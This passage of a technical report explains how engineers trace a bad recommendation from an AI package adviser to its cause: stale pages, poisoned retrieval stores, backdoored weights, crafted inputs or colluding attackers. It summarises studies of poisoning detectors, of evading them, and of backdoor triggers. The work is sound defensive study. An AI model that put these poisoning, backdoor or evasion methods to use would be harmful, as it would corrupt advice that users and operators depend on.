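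| Earlier version of the adviser | Training-poisoned | A bias or an honest fault that came with the update |
| Store without the suspect passages | Retrieval-poisoned | A stale or biased page |
| Cleaned input | Inference-manipulated | A backdoor whose trigger was in the input; a confusing ticket that nobody crafted |
| Feedback frozen | Adaptive | Any unrelated change since the freeze date |

A backdoor can easily be mistaken for a crafted input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if a certain short phrase comes first. If a ticket contained such a phrase, removing it would restore the right answer, although the fault is in the weights. Running the original ticket through another company's model helps distinguish the two failures, because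 a persuasive false claim may mislead that model too, but a meaningless trigger should not.

The validity date needs its own control. The engineer can run the question once with a past end date and once with a future one. If both versions change the answer, the model is reacting to the label rather than the date.

The engineer can freeze feedback by restoring the store and the adviser to a date before the agent's choices could have influenced either, but this also undoes every unrelated change since then. A cleaner test is to start hiding the agent's installed packages for a random half of its topics and publishing them for the other half. If errors then grow only on the published topics, someone or something is reacting to the agent.

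An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. The earlier version may already have been poisoned, the other company's model may share the bias, and the store may hold a second copy of the suspect page. A small model may also ignore a validity date, as some did in the stale-document study.

### Narrowing one recommendation to one cause

Suppose the package adviser recommends package B for resizing photographs, and B turns out to have security holes that nobody is fixing. Package A would have been a sound choice. The engineer runs each version of the question 20 times and counts how often the agent chooses B.

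| Test | Runs choosing B | Kinds left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | 19 of 20 | All six |
| No advice | 2 of 20 | All six |
| Question without the ticket | 18 of 20 | All but inference-manipulated |
| Earlier version of the adviser | 19 of 20 | All but inference-manipulated |
| Another company's model, same store | 18 of 20 | Stale, source-biased, retrieval-poisoned, adaptive |
| Feedback frozen | 19 of 20 | Stale, source-biased, retrieval-poisoned |
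| Store without the page that names B | 1 of 20 | Stale, source-biased, retrieval-poisoned |
| Page marked as valid until March 2025 | 2 of 20 | Stale, retrieval-poisoned |
| Edit history of the page | – | Stale |

The second row shows that the advice caused the harm, and the seventh shows that the advice came from one page. The earlier version rules out only recent poisoning, so training poisoning remains possible until the other company's model gives the same answer. Source bias remains possible for longer, because B's publisher might have written the page.

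The date in the eighth row has to come from outside the page. B's release history shows that its maintainers fixed faults promptly until March 2025, so the page's 2023 recommendation was sound at the time. That rules out a page that was biased or false from the start. Somebody could still have put an accurate old page back in the index on purpose, and no rerun can rule that out, because the text would be the same. But the edit history shows that the page has been in the index, unchanged, since 2023. The advice was therefore stale, and the repair is to replace the page and check others of the same age.

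### Answers that change by themselves

The engineer needs 20 runs because models' answers vary even when nothing else has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts to two small, older models at temperature 0, which should make output most predictable. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's produced distinct text. Different wording can give the same recommendation, so these figures overstate how often the advice would change.

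Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, compared meaning instead of wording. They repeatedly asked models for the main themes in the same customer feedback, and paired themes from two runs if they meant the same thing. If the runs return $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes and *M* of them match, the "theme churn" is

$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

For Claude Opus 4.8 with 1,000 records, average churn was 0.765. At that level, two lists of five themes would share only about one theme. Churn fell to 0.104 when the same model worked from stored categories instead of grouping the records again each time. The study didn't measure whether the steadier answers were more accurate.

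Long tasks are harder to repeat than single answers. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers scanned unchanged code twice with the same tool and got different numbers of findings. If a run contains *L* random decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs match on every decision is at most $\kappa^L$. For κ = 0.98 and 50 decisions, this upper limit is about 36%. An engineer should therefore restart from the saved input to the adviser, not from the beginning of the agent's task.

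With twenty runs, a fall from 19 choices of B to 2 is very unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 14 to 10 could easily be. Running many tests also produces false leads. If each of seven reruns independently had a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one would be about 30%.

### A fault-diagnosis study with a repeat control

The flip rate overstates the effect of advice because a model can change some of its answers by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Of the questions it gets right the first time, it will get 30% wrong the second time, so advice that has no effect would appear to have a flip rate of 30%. This bias can be removed by subtracting the share of those questions that the model gets wrong when asked again without the advice.

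*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) used this control in a study of industrial fault diagnosis. Seven recent language models diagnosed 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. Each model first gave a diagnosis from a summary of the plant's measurements. It then received the same prompt again, and finally the prompt with one added sentence giving the diagnosis of a specialist, a small statistical model that Kim had trained on other runs.

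The language models were right 64.7% of the time unaided and 77.4% with the specialist's advice. The specialist was right 83.3% of the time, so copying it would have been better. Choosing whichever source was right in each case would have reached 92.8%.

Bad advice probably caused some of the loss, but not all of it. In 99 of the 1,050 diagnoses, the language model was right unaided and the specialist was wrong. With advice, the model got 15 of these wrong, and in 14 it copied the specialist's error. The plain repeats produced the specialist's error in none of the 99, so ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation. In nine other cases, the model dropped a correct answer that the specialist had confirmed, which bad advice can't explain. The unadjusted flip rate is therefore 3.5%, or 24 of the 679 cases that the models had answered correctly unaided.

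Unused advice did more damage. In 295 cases only the specialist was right, and the language model remained wrong in 140 of them. Kim tried to improve the trust rule with two additions to the prompt:

| Prompt | Correct advice unused | Correct answers lost to bad advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 | 77.4% |
| Told to weigh both sources and not defer automatically | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 | 76.1% |
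| Also shown its own unaided diagnosis | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 | 72.2% |

Each addition protected more correct answers but wasted more good advice. The original prompt may already have encouraged this, because it described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence".

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed damaged bearings from vibration data and then read an engineer's suspicion, which named the wrong fault. On cases that a model had answered correctly unaided, the adjusted flip rate averaged 34% when the evidence was a general summary of the vibrations and 9.5% when it also included an explanation of which frequencies each fault produces. The comparison used between 14 and 36 cases per model. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements without adding information brought no such improvement.

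### One poisoned document in 10,000

An engineer who doesn't know which document to remove may scan the whole store with a detector. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. For every 10,000 documents, it will flag about 100 sound ones and, on average, 0.95 poisoned ones. A flagged document therefore has less than a 1% chance of being poisoned.

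Published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates than that. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that checks the passages retrieved for each question. It measures how strongly each word in a passage pushes the model towards answering, then raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across passages. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for each true one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screen.

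An alarm is much more likely to be right after an incident, because the engineer only has to search the passages the adviser retrieved. If one of five retrieved passages is poisoned, an alarm from a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would be right about 96% of the time. In a search of the whole store, a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors of this quality err independently, a document that both flag has about a 47% chance of being poisoned. A second detector that looks for the same unusual wording as the first would add much less.

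### Tracing an answer to a passage

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, groups tracing tools by whether they identify part of a prompt, a whole document or a dataset. RAGOrigin, presented by Zhang, Xin and colleagues in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), traces whole documents and automates the rerun without suspect passages. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of the size the adviser normally retrieves. The model answers from each group in turn until enough groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then scores every text in the groups it has examined on its similarity to the question as measured by the search model, its relevance in meaning, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It uses these scores to split the texts into two clusters, one suspected of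 causing the wrong answer and one not.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, including three they designed to evade it, and report that it remained accurate. It needs no access to the model's internals, but someone must first notice and report the wrong answer. It also assumes that poisoning caused the error, so it may label a page as poisoned when the page is only outdated.

An older tool, RAGForensics, uses a language model to check whether each passage supports the known wrong answer. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with three small models and compared it with TRACE on three sets of questions. RAGForensics detected between 85% and 99% of attacks, and TRACE detected between 95% and 100%. These figures don't include false alarms, and the attacker had planted five passages per question, the same number that the search returned.

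TRACE depends on repetition, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted page, and it can raise false alarms when sound passages agree. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three sound passages supported the right answer, although that test covered only 17 questions. The RAGOrigin paper reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer, which the false announcement of a package's new name would do.

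Sometimes a useful page contains only one bad sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a tool that traces an answer to particular characters in the retrieved text. The tool records the original run, then replays it to test how suspicious spans affect the answer. An engineer could then correct the sentence and keep the rest of the page.

### Tracing an answer to training data

If the fault is in the weights, the engineer can look for the training examples that caused it. A method called TracIn compares the change each training example would make to the model with the change that would make the bad output more likely. The result depends heavily on how one measures "more likely". *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested TracIn on a model whose backdoor worked on 80.9% of triggered prompts, and scored each ranking by AUPRC, which is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first. AUPRC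 was 0.872 when TracIn used the score the model gave to the harmful answer itself, but 0.481 when it used the model's average error over the whole response. Removing the top tenth of examples in the better ranking cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect results for a different method, which uses the model's internal representations. The training set had 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods such as TracIn did poorly there because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The search is also easy when 5% of the examples are poisoned. The 250 documents that were enough in the 2025 backdoor experiment were a far smaller share of the training data, so the base-rate problem would return.

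All these methods start from a known bad output, so an engineer who has lost the prompt that triggered it has nothing to trace. Judging examples separately can also miss the cause. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may not create a backdoor on its own but can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show which feature calls for the bad behaviour. The clean examples lack the trigger and have normal answers, so the model learns that the trigger makes the difference. An engineer who tested the suspect examples by training on them alone might therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

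### When there are two causes

Changing one thing at a time can fail if two faults each produce the same bad answer. Suppose somebody plants a page that recommends package B, agents follow it, and the company trains its next adviser on recordings of their work. The recommendation is now in both the store and the weights. The agent supply-chain experiment showed that an attack can reach a model's training in this way. The engineer's results might look like this, again as runs out of 20 that choose B:

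| | Page in the store | Page removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current adviser | 19 | 17 |
| Earlier adviser | 18 | 1 |

Removing the page alone barely helps, and restoring the earlier adviser alone doesn't help much either. An engineer who tried only these two reruns would wrongly conclude that neither the page nor the current adviser was at fault. The answer recovers only when both are changed together. The repair must cover the page, the adviser and the recordings, or the next round of training will bring the fault back.

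Two faults can also depend on each other, as a backdoor's poisoned weights and its trigger do. Either cleaning the input or restoring an earlier adviser would then give the right answer, but the two results would suggest different kinds of failure.

Testing every combination of six changes takes 1,280 runs, at 20 runs for each of the 64 combinations, not counting the run without advice. The engineer can use fewer runs by testing the suspected causes one at a time. Removing each one alone from the original set-up shows which are necessary for the failure. The engineer then removes them all and restores each one alone, which shows which can cause the failure by themselves. This takes 12 conditions instead of 64, but it can miss a failure that needs two causes if either has a substitute.

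### Attackers who work together

Different people may be responsible for the two faults. In *SoK*, a review of research on colluding attackers, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) found 28 papers in which an attack during training helps a later attack and 12 in which both attacks happen while the model is in use. To predict whether two attacks will combine well, they compare what the first changes with what the second needs. For instance, poisoning can add rare examples to the training data, and models are easier to mislead on inputs that resemble rare examples. One attacker could therefore corrupt the training data and sell knowledge of the corruption to another, who crafts the inputs.

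Attackers can also share what they learn from a system in use. One attacker may send a model thousands of queries to find an input that fools it, discarding most of the replies. A second attacker can use those replies to train a copy of the model, then search for misleading inputs on the copy. The operator's logs would show few of the second attacker's failed attempts.

Some attacks do not combine well. Duddu and colleagues predict that poisoning a model makes it harder to copy, because the copy learns rare examples badly. Most of the combinations they examine aim to steal a model or expose its training data rather than distort advice, and their list of attacks has no separate entry for planting documents in a store.

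A rerun cannot establish collusion, because two coordinated attackers may leave the same faults as two strangers or one person acting twice. Account names, payment records and the timing of uploads may distinguish these cases.

### The records to keep

Each test depends on records that somebody must save before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
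| Dates | When somebody wrote, added, edited or replaced each passage, and when it stopped applying | The rerun with a validity date |
| Provenance | The author, account and channel, including for summaries of other pages | Separating a neglected page from a replayed one; finding a biased source |
| Versions | The adviser, search model, settings and training data | The rerun with an earlier adviser; tracing to training examples |
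| Retrieved passages | Full text, rank and score | The rerun without suspect passages |
| Inputs | The complete prompt, with any tickets and messages | The plain repeat and the cleaned input |
| Actions | What the consumer did, which advice it accepted, and who could see this | The frozen-feedback test |

The team needs to save the full text of the passages because a link may later lead to an edited page. Bagal and colleagues saved a "receipt" for each run that identified the software version, settings, times, attempts and raw output. It also included a hash of the data, a short code that almost certainly changes if anybody alters the data. Kim didn't keep the exact prompts for one of the bearing datasets, which limits how closely anyone can repeat that part of the study. A team using a hosted model also depends on the provider to keep the old version available.

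Complete logs are hard to read. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even strong models struggled to find the faulty step in raw logs. The paper presents software that lists a system's recurring failures based on its past runs. On one set of logs, labels from such a list matched human experts' labels more closely than labels from a hand-written list did (0.682 against 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

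Feeding logs straight back to an agent can do harm. Purkayastha (2026), in *When Thinking Before Retrieval Hurts*, logged a search agent's repeated and empty queries, which helped explain its failures. When the agent received short hints based on these logs, its average ranking score fell from 0.41 to 0.29, where 1 means a correct result always comes first. By contrast, a coding agent succeeded 70% of the time with feedback from Cemri and colleagues' failure lists, compared with 60% with free-text criticism. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of feedback, so a team would need to test such hints on its own agent before relying on them.
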